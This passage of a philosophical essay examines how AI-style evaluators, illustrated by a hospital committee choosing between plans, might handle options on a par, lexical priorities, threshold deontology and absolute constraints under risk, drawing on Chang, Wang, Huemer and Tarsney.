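Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that parity limits what AI can decide. Machine learning needs an objective function, which turns each result into one number, and no such function can represent a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, concludes instead that engineers should build machines that recognise hard choices, meaning choices between options on a par. She allows a machine to flip a coin when it faces uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but in a hard choice "it is never intrinsically permissible to flip a coin". "Intrinsically" means on the basis of how the options relate to each other, so the claim doesn't cover other reasons for flipping a coin, such as a need to save time.

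*Aligning AI with Human Values*, a draft by Chang (2025), describes how this would work. The machine can choose the first option, choose the second, flip a coin, or report a hard choice. In her example, a hiring program rates Arun as more productive and Bing as more creative in a team, and reports that they are on a par. The hiring committee may then commit to productivity. If it does, the program increases the importance of productivity just enough to put Arun ahead, keeps its previous rankings, and applies the change to later candidates.

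The committee may instead "drift", choosing Arun for his good points without committing to productivity in general. The program then records Arun as ahead of Bing in this case but still treats such choices as hard. Chang insists that a commitment must be real. If the committee only pretends to commit, the program will later rank a slightly more productive candidate first when, by the committee's actual values, the choice is still hard. For the same reason, even a perfect prediction of what people would commit to can't replace the commitment.

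In the hospital's case, committing to benefit could mean raising the lower end of the range to just above 0.368, so that A wins throughout. The committee would then use the narrower range for later plans. Chang accepts that verdicts will depend on the order in which cases arrive, because people's values develop through their choices. This is easier to accept in one person's life than in a public institution, where two groups of patients with the same claims could get different treatment because the committee made a commitment in between. The hospital would at least have to announce such a change as it would any other change of policy.

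*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes two problems. One, the Identification Problem, is that current AI agents can't tell when they face a hard choice. Wang calls options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal, which includes options on a par. An agent that adds up weighted rewards always finds a winner or a tie. Some programs instead list every option that no other option dominates, but the list can contain several options even when the choice is easy. It could include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the second option is better on one criterion, providing cake. The list also doesn't distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones.

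Wang argues that training on people's choices doesn't solve this, because a choice can have several explanations. Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have deliberated until she preferred it. Language models can call a choice hard, but Wang considers this role-play rather than a real weighing of options. The difference may not matter to a hospital that only wants a reliable warning. Wang's more practical objection is that training a model to give such warnings would require people who can distinguish incomparability from indifference and uncertainty, which few people can do.

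Wang proposes an ensemble, a group of reward functions with slightly different weights. (A reward function gives the number that a learning machine is trained to accumulate.) The agent prefers an option only if every function scores it higher, and treats the choice as hard if the functions conflict. This is the same idea as the set of value functions. Wang hasn't tested it, but the hospital's version needs only a table of totals. The hard part is deciding which functions to include, which is a moral judgement rather than a technical limit.

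The Resolution Problem would remain even if an ensemble worked. Wang says resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, and that people do this partly by revising their own aims. If Sartre's student decided to join the Free French in this way, he would also change who he was. Known AI agents can revise their aims only within procedures that people have designed. Wang doubts we should want them to revise their aims more freely, since they might adopt ones that conflict with ours.

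The remaining options are to pick at random or ask a person. Wang thinks a random pick is fine for choosing a holiday but not for the student's choice, and notes that a self-driving car can't refer every hard choice to its passenger. Chang accepts that human review is slow and concludes that AI is less suitable for areas with many hard choices. The hospital rarely adopts plans and has time to deliberate, so it can send the choice between A and C back to its committee.

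### Whether risk forces a trade-off rate

McCay suggests in *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* that incomparable values may obstruct the alignment of AI with human values. A reader objects in a comment that nobody could act on such a view. Almost any act has some chance of sacrificing one value for another, so we would be paralysed if the two were incomparable. One can add that we do take and refuse risks, which reveals how much of one value we will trade for another.

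Suppose a change to the hospital's plan would certainly add one point of benefit but might reduce consent by five points. With a weight of w on benefit, the change is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is below w divided by 2.5(1 − w). This limit is about 17% when w is 0.30 and about 33% when w is 0.45, so the change is worthwhile under every function in the set if the risk is below 17% and under none if it is above 33%. The hospital can act on most small risks without a single trade-off rate.

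Between those limits, a single decision, such as accepting a 25% risk, doesn't show whether the hospital has a settled rate or picked freely, like Wang's traveller to Lisbon. But suppose it accepts the change at a 30% risk and later refuses the same change at 20%. Reversing both decisions would have given the same benefit with less risk. To avoid such waste, the hospital needs a fixed cut-off, and a cut-off of 25% amounts to a weight of about 0.385. If it used that weight everywhere, it would also rank A above C.

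The objection therefore gives an evaluator that faces many risks a good reason to act as if it had one rate. It doesn't show that the rate is correct, because any fixed cut-off between 17% and 33% would avoid the waste equally well. It also doesn't show that A was better than C before the hospital adopted the cut-off.

It is more damaging to the view that there is no rate at which two values can be traded. If the committee's set included every possible weighting, the functions would never all accept even a small risk to consent in return for more benefit. The set would then rank one option above another only if the first was at least as good on every criterion. The hospital would be permitted too much rather than paralyzed, since under Sen's rule it could do almost anything that wasn't plainly wasteful.

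The same comment also argues that we should act as if two options were comparable, because we can't be certain they aren't. If they are incomparable, we have no reason to choose one over the other, so our choice matters only if they are comparable. But this argument doesn't determine which option to choose. If A and C are comparable, either might be better, depending on the correct weight. To use the argument, the committee would need to know how probable each weight is, and it has no basis for assigning those probabilities.

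## Deciding whether good ends may justify harmful means

The committee can settle the choice between A and C by fixing a weight. If A wins, its greater benefit has made up for weaker consent. In a weighted sum with no upper limit on benefit, a large enough benefit could also make up for having no consent at all, or for deliberately harming someone. The committee can put the same three considerations into designs that don't allow this, though each has its own drawback.

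### The price that finite weights set

With the earlier weights of 0.5 for benefit and 0.25 each for fairness and consent, a gain of half a point of benefit offsets the loss of one point of consent. In general, the benefit needed to offset the loss of one point of consent is the weight on consent divided by the weight on benefit. As long as both weights are finite and benefit has some weight, some finite gain in benefit would offset any loss of consent. Even if the committee made consent a thousand times as heavy as benefit, a gain of 10,000 points of benefit would offset the loss of all ten points of consent.

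Whether a plan's benefits can outweigh a violation depends on how high the benefit scale goes. If benefit counts lives saved, the scale has no obvious upper limit, and saving enough lives outweighs any violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes the standard test case, Transplant, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Suppose a value function counts each life as 1 and subtracts a further 10 for killing someone. Killing the patient then scores 5 − 1 − 10 = −6, so the surgeon must not do it. If his organs could save twelve people, killing him would score +1, and a surgeon who maximised this function would have to do it.

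### Four ways to build in a rule

Suppose the committee decides that a consent score below 6 means staff will treat some patients without properly asking them, and it wants a rule against this. Plans A and B break the rule, and C complies with it. A+, the version of A with clearer consent forms, also complies, with a consent score of 6 and a total of 6.50. Suppose also that in an epidemic the hospital could adopt plan G, which has the same fairness and consent scores as A but a benefit score of 40, for a total of 21.75.

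In the table, t is a plan's weighted total, b is its benefit and c is its consent. The last three columns show the winner on the original menu, with A+ added, and with G added instead of A+.

| Design | Formula | A, B, C | With A+ | With G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | Highest t, after subtracting 1 if c < 6 | A | A+ | G |
| Threshold | Keep plans with c ≥ 6, and others only if b is at least 8 higher than in every plan with c ≥ 6; then highest t | C | A+ | G |
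| Lexical priority | Highest c; t breaks ties | C | C | C |
| Filter | Keep plans with c ≥ 6; then highest t | C | A+ | C |

The weighted penalty is the easiest to add to an existing program, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh it. A scores higher than C until the penalty reaches 1.25. A penalty of 100 would rule out A and G, but not a similar plan with another 200 points of benefit.

Under lexical priority, no amount of other good can make up for a lower consent score, and the committee would probably find this too strict. It ranks C above A+, although A+ obeys the rule and does three times as much good. It would do the same for a plan that scored 9.1 on consent and 0 on everything else. Other considerations matter only when two plans have exactly the same consent score, which may almost never happen.

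The filter doesn't have this fault, because consent stops having priority once a plan reaches 6. It corresponds to what the American philosopher Robert Nozick called side constraints, which limit how we may pursue good results but aren't themselves results to pursue. But the filter rejects G however bad the epidemic is, and it permits nothing if A and B are the only plans available. Brown's argument showed that a maximiser always permits at least one option when the number of options is finite.

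A threshold lets the hospital adopt G without letting it adopt A. The committee has to defend the number 8, and it also has to be careful about what it measures the 8 points from. Consider three new plans:

| Plan | Benefit | Fairness | Consent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 12 | 2 | 5 | 7.75 |
| J | 9 | 0 | 6 | 6.00 |
| K | 3 | 10 | 10 | 6.50 |

If only H and K are available, H has 9 more points of benefit, which is enough to override the rule, so H wins because its total is higher. Between K and J, which both obey the rule, K wins. Between J and H, the rule excludes H, because H has only 3 more points of benefit than J. H therefore beats K, K beats J and J beats H. These verdicts form a cycle, so no single value function over the plans could produce them.

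The committee could avoid the circle by measuring every gain from a fixed level, such as the benefit of the hospital's present plan. Each plan would then pass or fail on its own scores alone. But the hospital could break the rule for H even when J would do nearly as much good without breaking it. That harm would be hard to justify because it would be unnecessary.

### When one number can express a priority

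One value function can reproduce almost all of the filter's verdicts. It gives a plan with total t the value t/(t + 1) if the plan breaks the rule, and 1 + t/(t + 1) if the plan obeys it. A and G, which break the rule, get 0.86 and 0.96, while C, which obeys it, gets 1.83. Among plans that all break the rule, or all obey it, a higher total gives a higher value. But since t/(t + 1) never reaches 1, no benefit can lift a plan that breaks the rule above one that obeys it. The function differs from the filter only when every plan breaks the rule, because the filter then rejects them all, whereas the function still ranks one highest.

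This works because the rule has only two levels, obeyed and broken. Lexical priority for consent needs a separate interval of values for every consent score, and if scores are continuous, the real numbers can't hold that many intervals without overlap. The economist Gérard Debreu proved this in 1954. Let consent and benefit each take any value from 0 to 10, ignore fairness, and suppose that some value function gives the lexical ranking.

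1. At each consent score, a plan with a benefit of 10 ranks above a plan with a benefit of 0. Their values therefore have a gap between them.
2. Every gap between two numbers contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of whole numbers.
3. Any plan with a higher consent score ranks above every plan with a lower one. So the gaps for different consent scores never overlap, and each contains a fraction that the others don't.
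4. There would then be at least as many fractions as there are real numbers from 0 to 10. But we can put all the fractions in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved that we can't do this with the real numbers.

So no value function can represent this ranking. A program can still use the ranking by storing two numbers for each plan and comparing the second numbers only when the first are equal. The theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of plans, where a value function can represent any complete and transitive ranking.

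Bounded scales allow an exception. If benefit runs from 0 to 10 and consent moves in whole points, a weighted sum gives the same verdicts as lexical priority as long as the weight on consent is more than ten times the weight on benefit. With weights of 11 and 1, a point of consent is worth 11 points of benefit, which is more than any plan can offer. A scores 9 + 55 = 64, B scores 6 + 11 = 17 and C scores 3 + 99 = 102, which matches their order on consent. At exactly ten times, ten points of benefit would tie with one point of consent. If fairness counts too, the weight on consent has to exceed ten times the combined weights on benefit and fairness.

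The exception fails if the scales change. If consent moved in half points, the weight would have to be more than twenty times as large, and the required weight would grow without limit as the steps got smaller. If the hospital considered a plan with A's consent score and a benefit of 50, it would total 105 and beat C. An auditor who finds a very large weight in a program should therefore check whether anything guarantees that the other scores stay within a fixed range.

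### Trading effects and using people

So far, we have treated a violation as a low score, but many people also care whether someone was harmed as a means of helping others. A hospital that buys a scanner instead of hiring nurses gives up benefits to some patients in order to benefit others. Nearly all budgets involve such tradeoffs, and few of us would say the hospital harmed the first group as a means of helping the second.

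The usual illustration compares Transplant with Trolley, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think switching the trolley is permissible but condemn the surgeon in Transplant. Yet in both cases, one person dies if the agent acts and five die if the agent does nothing. A function that takes only these results as input must give the two acts the same value, whatever its weights. To treat them differently, the evaluator needs information about the acts themselves.

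The hospital's consent score describes how staff treat patients, so it contains some of this information, but not enough. Suppose that under one plan, staff fail to ask some patients because the forms are badly organised. Under another, staff avoid asking because the patients would refuse and the plan depends on using their tissue. Both plans might score 5 on consent, even though only the second uses people.

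Philosophers disagree about which feature of the act matters. Some say it is intention. Under the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, we must never intend an evil such as an innocent person's death, either as an end or as a means, but may sometimes cause one that we only foresee. The surgeon intends to kill his patient, while the person at the switch would be glad if the worker escaped. Others focus on whether the agent causes the death, and judge redirecting an existing threat more leniently than creating a new one. A third group focuses on whether the rescue requires the victim. The five workers would survive if the side track were empty, but the surgeon can't save anyone without the healthy patient's body.

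These tests can give different verdicts. Someone who switches the trolley because he hates the man on the side track acts wrongly by the test of intention but permissibly by the test of use. In a variant by Judith Jarvis Thomson, the side track loops back to the main one, so that only the man's body stops the trolley from reaching the five. Switching the trolley then uses the man, although it still only redirects an existing threat. Builders therefore have to choose a test before they can add the missing input.

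The test of use is probably the easiest to check, because we can remove the victim from the description and see whether the benefit disappears. Intentions are harder to check. Critics of double effect object that people can evade it by finding another purpose for the same act, and a department seeking approval for its plan could describe a means as a side effect.

### Killing one to prevent five killings

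An evaluator that takes the act as an input can count killing as bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* reports that philosophers now usually understand an act's outcome broadly enough to include the act. That could account for the verdict on Transplant, where the five would otherwise die of organ failure, but it doesn't help if the five would otherwise be murdered. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard gives a case in which the Mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Many people think you still must not kill. But if killings are bad, five are presumably worse than one, so counting them favours killing the sixth.

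A bigger penalty for killing can't fix this, because it applies to the five killings as well. No other single ranking of outcomes can fix it either, if everyone has to follow it. Nair (2019), in *Fault Lines in Ethical Theory*, gives a short proof based on one by Brown. Suppose that if Mary doesn't murder someone, John will, and if John doesn't, Mary will. Either Mary murders and John doesn't, or John murders and Mary doesn't. If the first outcome is better, a theory that requires whatever has the better outcome requires Mary to murder. If the second is better, it requires John to murder. If they are equally good, it requires neither of them to refrain. So no ranking makes murder wrong for both Mary and John.

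A consequentialist might accept a tie, since it at least doesn't require anyone to murder. Howard retells a case by Mark Schroeder in which even a tie isn't possible. Hans, Franz and Jens can each kill someone and so prevent the other two from killing. We assume that an extra killing always makes an outcome worse.

1. If Hans must not kill, the outcome in which Franz and Jens kill is better than the one in which only Hans does.
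2. The outcome in which only Hans kills is better than the one in which Hans and Franz do.
3. So it is better that Franz and Jens kill than that Hans and Franz do.
4. Starting from Jens instead, the same steps show that it is better that Hans and Franz kill than that Franz and Jens do.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. The usual solution is to give each agent a separate ranking. Suppose everyone counts a killing by someone else as −1 and a killing they commit themselves as −10. Hans then gives −10 to the outcome in which he kills and −2 to the one in which the others do, so he should refrain. The same goes for Franz and Jens. Each of them has an ordinary value function, and the three functions don't contradict each other because they evaluate outcomes for different people.

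Under these weights, Hans would still have to kill if this prevented eleven killings by others. S. Andrew Schroeder notes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that an absolute ban on lying would require each agent to give infinite disvalue to her own lies. However, infinity isn't a real number, and if every lie has a value of minus infinity, telling one lie is no better than telling ten. If the agent also must not lie now to prevent her own later lies, the ranking has to depend on the time as well as on the agent.

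Howard proposes an alternative in which everyone shares one standard of value. Lois Lane may prefer help from Superman to help from Clark Kent because she doesn't know they are the same man. Howard argues that the value of an outcome can similarly depend on how it appears to the person choosing. Hans can think of one outcome as "I kill someone", while Jens can only think of it as "Hans kills someone", and the outcome can be worse under the first description. For a programmer, this is much the same as having separate rankings. A program that advises several doctors must either store a function for each doctor or take an input for whether the doctor asking would do the killing.

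### Whether this is still consequentialism

Rewriting a rival moral theory as a ranking of outcomes is called consequentializing. Its defenders usually say they want to keep the attractive idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, without having to approve of the surgeon. Mark Schroeder objects that the rewritten theory replaces "best" with "best relative to the agent". We understand what it means for an outcome to be good, or to be good for Hans, as eating a meal might be. But the outcome in which Hans avoids doing harm himself needn't be good for him, and it is unclear what else "good relative to Hans" means.

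Defenders such as Douglas Portmore explain separate rankings by what each agent has most reason to prefer. A parent may reasonably prefer her own child's safety to another child's, without thinking that the world would be worse if the other child were saved instead. Similarly, each of us has a special responsibility for our own acts, so Hans has more reason to avoid killing than to prevent killings by others. This explanation makes sense of separate rankings, but it changes the attractive idea that it is always permissible to do the most good into the claim that it is always permissible to bring about whatever one has most reason to prefer. A critic can accept the original idea without accepting the new claim.

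James Dreier thinks that two theories that give the same verdicts in every possible case differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Andrew Schroeder replies that a moral theory should also explain its verdicts. A Kantian says that killing a sixth person to save five would fail to respect him as an end in himself, and a consequentialist says that it would lead to a worse outcome, so they disagree even if both would refuse to kill him. The explanation also affects what we would say about new cases, because we would look for the features it cites.

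An auditor who finds a value function in a program therefore learns little about the moral theory behind it. Its designer may think that only results matter, or may have worked out the prohibitions first and chosen numbers to match. Philippa Foot suspected that starting with the prohibitions is the natural order. She argued that we have no idea of a best outcome except the one that benevolence would favour among the acts that justice permits, which amounts to the filter design.

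### The case for and against making exceptions

Consequentialists have a simple argument against rules like the one that stops Hans. Rawling presents it in *Deontology* as the claim that if intentionally killing innocent people is bad, there should be as little of it as possible, other things being equal, so you may have to kill one person yourself to prevent more killings. Someone who refuses lets more people suffer what she objects to. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results.

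The essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* adds that distinctions such as that between doing and allowing harm don't matter in the right way to the people who might be harmed. *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* argues that bystanders have no reason to hope that an agent will keep to her constraints, because they don't share her special concern for her own acts. If five strangers are about to die, the rest of us have most reason to hope that she saves them.

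One reply is that wrongs to different people don't add up, since nobody suffers all five murders. But then deaths don't add up either, and there would be no reason to turn the trolley away from the five, or even to avoid turning it towards them. Frances Kamm's better reply is that constraints express people's status as inviolable, which means that others may not use them in certain ways. Killing one person to prevent five murders wouldn't make anyone more inviolable. If it were permissible, nobody would have that status, including the five. This explains how someone can care about victims without trying to minimise their number. It may not satisfy the five, who could reasonably prefer survival to inviolability.

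Absolutists hold that no benefit can justify certain acts. Their view appeals to anyone who might be the victim, because otherwise a large enough benefit to others could justify harming them. It also avoids having to decide exactly how many lives would justify a violation. And if the bans cover only what people do, they conflict less often than one might expect. For the person at the switch, the ban on killing rules out only diverting the trolley, because leaving it alone fails to save five people but kills no one.

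Catastrophes pose a difficulty for absolutism. If torturing one innocent person were the only way to find a bomb that would kill a million others, an absolutist would have to let the million die. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying that we should do justice even if the world perishes. Some philosophers have tried to avoid the question. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that a decent person wouldn't consider such an act at all, and Bernard Williams thought that these situations lie beyond morality. Neither response helps a committee that has to write its rule in advance.

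Moderate deontologists accept constraints with thresholds, which means a constraint can be overridden when enough is at stake. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, contrasts Leona, a surgeon in a version of Transplant, with Janik, who can stop a series of nuclear bombs from killing millions only by killing a bystander who has a detonator inside him. On the moderate view, Leona must not kill but Janik may. An absolutist has to reject the verdict about Janik, and a simple consequentialist has to reject the verdict about Leona.

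Johnson argues that Janik's constraint still applies after he has reached the threshold, so the view does not turn into consequentialism with a large penalty, and that his feelings show this. Suppose that an entrepreneur, Claudia, saves 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars, and that Janik saves 10,001 by killing one. We would admire Claudia for acting gladly and without hesitation, but we would worry about Janik's character if he acted that way. He should feel what Johnson, following Stephen de Wijze, calls tragic remorse, and may owe some kind of reparation, even though he did the right thing.

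This shows that a constraint can still matter after it is overridden, as Ross thought a broken promise does. It is weaker evidence that the theory isn't consequentialist, because a consequentialist could also want people to feel terrible about killing, since those who don't are dangerous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology, it may even be possible to show that the sliding-scale view, a moderate view on which worse wrongs have higher thresholds, always gives the same verdicts as a consequentialism that puts extra weight on the agent's own acts.

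### Whether thresholds are arbitrary

*Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes threshold deontology as the view that killing an innocent person to save two or three others is wrong, but becomes permissible or even mandatory if the number saved is large enough. Larry Alexander, a critic of the view, asks where the threshold is supposed to come from. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), the threshold deontologist Michael Moore reports Alexander's suspicion that such exceptions are foreign to the theory and were added to save it from counterexamples.

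Anthony Ellis's *Deontology and the Arbitrary* develops the problem with a series of cases. In Act 1 you murder one person to save one hostage, in Act 2 you murder one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A moderate thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is permissible. She therefore seems committed to four claims:

1. At some number, the act changes from wrong to right.
2. Any choice of that number is arbitrary.
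3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

These claims can't all be true. Moderates most often reject the first and say the change is gradual, as when someone takes a heap apart grain by grain. Ellis answers that this only replaces an arbitrary number with an arbitrary range. If nobody can say why the change comes at 56, nobody can say why it comes somewhere between 50 and 60 instead of between 7 and 20. With colours, our shared use of the words settles roughly where red ends and orange begins. Moral agreement can't settle where the moral change comes, because a person must be able to think that her whole society is wrong.

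Thresholds also create odd incentives. Alexander points out that someone one life short of the threshold might reach it by endangering another person, who would then be among those saved. An auditor can test for this by making a case slightly worse and seeing whether a forbidden plan becomes permissible.

Ellis wants to keep the middle ground, and suggests treating this part of morality more like law. The aim of a speed limit is roughly to reduce danger. That aim supports a range of reasonable limits, and the legislature may pick any number within it. This works well for the hospital, which can explain its consent rule by what patients need in order to trust it, and then choose a threshold of 8 even though 7 or 9 would also have been reasonable. The drawback is that the act is no longer wrong because of its nature alone, which is what made the rule deontological.

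Moderates can also reply that their opponents have the same problem. Ellis thinks thresholds are arbitrary because the wrongness of an act and the badness of its results have no common measure. But the committee couldn't show that a weight of 0.375 on benefit was better than 0.36, even though it was only trading benefit against fairness and consent. Any evaluator that weighs different things relies on some number it can't fully justify, including a consequentialist who cares about more than welfare. An absolutist avoids the number by allowing no exceptions, but still has to say how much coercion invalidates consent.

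A parallel debate about moral status suggests a further reply. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that crossing such a threshold brings a moderate, not radical, shift in status. If the same is true of constraints, the threshold's exact position matters less. Killing to save slightly too few people would be wrong but close to justified, and killing to save just enough would be permissible but would still call for remorse and reparation. By contrast, the hospital's threshold excludes a plan that breaks the rule at 7.9 extra points of benefit, but at 8 lets it compete as if the rule didn't exist. The committee could soften the jump by still penalizing such plans once they reach the threshold, and by promising compensation to the patients affected.

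### What commits an evaluator to harmful means

A utilitarian who cares only about welfare would still have to tell the surgeon to kill his patient if there were no further consequences. An absolutist may care about welfare, fairness, promises and consent, and would tell him not to. So having several considerations is neither necessary nor sufficient for letting good ends justify harmful means. Giving each option a single number doesn't settle the matter either, because a value function can rank every plan that breaks a rule below every plan that obeys it.

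The hospital's commitment depends on how it combines the scores. If it uses a weighted sum with no limit on benefit, it has agreed in advance to treat patients without proper consent whenever the benefit is large enough, even if nobody on the committee has thought about plan G. If it uses a threshold, it has agreed to do so above a stated level, and if it uses the filter, it has refused. All four designs use the same considerations and scores, so an auditor has to examine the formula to tell which commitment the hospital has made.

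## Applying absolute limits when outcomes are uncertain

The filter rejects any plan that scores below 6 on consent, however much good it would do. So far the committee has known every consent score for certain, but in practice these scores are forecasts. A nurse may hand a form to the wrong patient, or an interpreter may mistranslate a question, so any plan has some chance of treating people without proper consent. The committee has to decide how large that chance must be before the filter rejects a plan.

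Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem for absolute rules in general. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, retells their main example. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. You can't tell whether he is deliberately attacking them or doesn't know he is a threat. Your moral theory lets you kill him in the first case but absolutely forbids it in the second.

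In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) showed that the problem affects every view that gives one consideration lexical priority over another. Derek Parfit, for example, suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. Someone who agrees still has to decide how much to give up for a small chance of a new masterpiece.

### Three possible answers

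If the committee rejected any plan with any chance of a violation, it would have to reject C along with the others and would have nothing left to choose from. Huemer points out that anything I do might break a promise I have forgotten, so if I must never risk breaking a promise, I am not allowed to do anything. On Parfit's view, the same policy would send charitable money to artists instead of the poor, because almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece with enough training.

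Suppose instead that the filter rejects only plans that are certain to break the rule. Almost no plan is certain to do so. Plan G, which did so much good in the epidemic, had a forecast consent score of 5, but its staff might still ask every patient properly, so G would pass the filter and win. Nearly any plan with enough benefit would also pass and win, so the rule would protect almost nobody.

That leaves a limit somewhere in between, such as 5%. The exact number is hard to justify. Tarsney asks how a 28% risk of breaking a promise could be strictly forbidden if there is nothing wrong with a 27% risk. A limit also causes trouble when someone takes more than one risk.

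### How two permitted acts can add up to a forbidden one

Suppose the hospital is considering an emergency unit and a screening programme. Both would do a great deal of good, and each has an independent 4% chance of treating someone without proper consent. If the limit is 5%, the committee may approve either one alone. But the chance that at least one of them breaks the rule is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the committee must not approve both.

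The committee will approve both programmes if it votes on them at separate meetings, but reject them if they arrive as a single proposal. The patients, benefits and risks are the same in both cases, and the committee applies the same rule correctly each time. It reaches opposite verdicts because the rule limits the risk of each act but doesn't define where one act ends and the next begins.

Two acts can each be permissible without being permissible together. In one of Huemer's examples, cutting either a bomb's red wire or its blue wire defuses it, but cutting both sets it off. He therefore relies on a narrower principle: if it is appropriate to do each of two acts whether or not you do the other, it is appropriate to do both. The bomb example doesn't violate this principle, since you shouldn't cut the red wire after cutting the blue one. The hospital's limit does violate it, because neither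 programme changes the other's risks or benefits.

The same thing happens in reverse when a rule requires acts instead of forbidding them. Suppose you have $20,000 to give away, and two artists each need $10,000 to continue their work. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below the threshold. If you judge each gift separately, both are mistakes and the money should go to the poor. But the chance that at least one artist will produce a masterpiece is above the threshold, so you should support both if you judge the gifts together.

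### Limiting the total risk, or each person's risk

The committee could avoid the contradiction by considering every combination of programmes at once. It would permit either programme alone but not both, so approving the emergency unit would use up most of the allowance and rule out the screening programme. But the committee would then have to decide which other acts count towards the total. If a procedure carries a 0.1% risk each week, the total risk is 4.97% after 51 weeks and 5.07% after 52. The hospital would have to stop in the last week of the year, even though the procedure had not changed.

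Huemer makes the same objection with criminal trials. Suppose that courts must never knowingly punish the innocent, that the permitted risk of doing so is 5%, and that they convict only when the chance of innocence is less than a thousandth of that limit, or 1 in 20,000. This seems more than careful enough. Yet if every conviction carried a risk that high, the chance that at least one convicted person was innocent would pass 5% at the 1,026th conviction. If each juror counted only her own past verdicts, two members of the same jury might need different amounts of evidence to convict the same defendant.

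Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individuals rather than sums of people, so the limit should apply to the risk that each patient faces. If the two programmes treat different patients, nobody faces more than a 4% risk, and the committee may approve both however it divides the decision. The original problem remains only for patients who take part in both.

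This reply has a strange consequence when someone chooses victims at random. Huemer imagines a soldier, Joe, who can end a just war in two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can destroy a city of a million innocent people, which a computer picks at random from ten such cities. Either act would save many times more lives than it took. If nobody may face more than a 10% risk, Joe must not shoot the brother but may destroy a city. Limiting each person's risk works better in the hospital case than in Joe's, but the committee would still need some limit on the number of victims.

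### Deriving a limit from dominance

Tarsney uses a principle called stochastic dominance to try to show that at least one limit isn't arbitrary. One option dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. It is hard to see why anyone would choose a dominated option, since the other option is at least as likely to reach any level of value she might want.

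In his example, you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house today. You can't remember whether you did, and you can't ask her. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If you did promise, keeping your word is better than any amount of fun, and breaking it is worse than any amount of boredom. The table gives the chance that each option turns out at least this good.

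| Option | 5 or better | 20 or better | Keeping a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint, if a promise is 50% likely | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Game, if a promise is 50% likely | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Paint, if a promise is 49% likely | 100% | 49% | 49% |
| Game, if a promise is 49% likely | 51% | 51% | 0% |

At 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level, so you must paint. At 49%, the game has a better chance of reaching 20, so painting no longer dominates it. The 50% limit comes from the structure of the choice, so nobody has to pick it. It falls to 40% if there is also a one-in-three chance that your team will lose and spoil the afternoon.

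A 50% limit is far too lenient for serious wrongs, since it would let a judge punish someone with a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney acknowledges this and treats dominance as a minimum that stricter principles could add to. The argument also requires keeping a promise to carry the same special weight as breaking one. If the hospital gets no special credit for avoiding a violation, a risky programme with a higher benefit always has a better chance of reaching that benefit, so dominance never rules it out.

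Dominance becomes more demanding when an agent is also uncertain about value from other sources, a situation *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) studies. The limit can then come arbitrarily close to zero, and it can be lower for more serious violations. But an evaluator that uses this version must estimate this background uncertainty, and the limit will change with that estimate.

For combined acts, Tarsney proposes that we evaluate each choice separately. A combination has no risk limit of its own, and whether it is permitted depends only on whether its parts are. He relies on the familiar idea that absolute rules forbid telling a lie now even to avoid telling five later. If these rules never trade one choice against another, he argues, there is no reason to add up the risks of several choices. The committee may therefore approve both programmes, even on a single ballot, because it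 still controls separately whether each one goes ahead.

However, suppose a supplier offers the two programmes only as a package. The committee then has one choice, with a risk of 7.84%, and must refuse. The same patients would face the same risks as before, but the committee may accept those risks only if it could have refused one of them. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive. He thinks an absolutist has to accept something at least as odd, and shows why with a series of cases:

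1. Someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others.
2. So a thousand people may each do this independently, with different victims and different people to save.
3. So one person may do it a thousand times during her life.
4. So she may do it a thousand times at once.
5. So she may carry out all thousand choices by pressing one button.
6. So she may press the button as a single choice, when she can't run the risks separately.
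7. So she may press it even if the risks are linked in a way that guarantees exactly ten innocent deaths.
8. So she may press it even if she knows the names of the ten.

The last step permits knowingly killing ten people to save 10,000, which an absolutist considers impermissible. Tarsney thinks the absolutist should stop at step 6, where many choices become one. I find this hard to accept, because a victim has no reason to care whether the button carried out one choice or a thousand. But stopping at step 1 would forbid nearly everything, and stopping at step 3 would give each person a lifetime allowance of risk.

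### Ignoring improbable outcomes

In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) argues that views with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance if they use more of decision theory's tools. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) explains and criticises the resulting rule.

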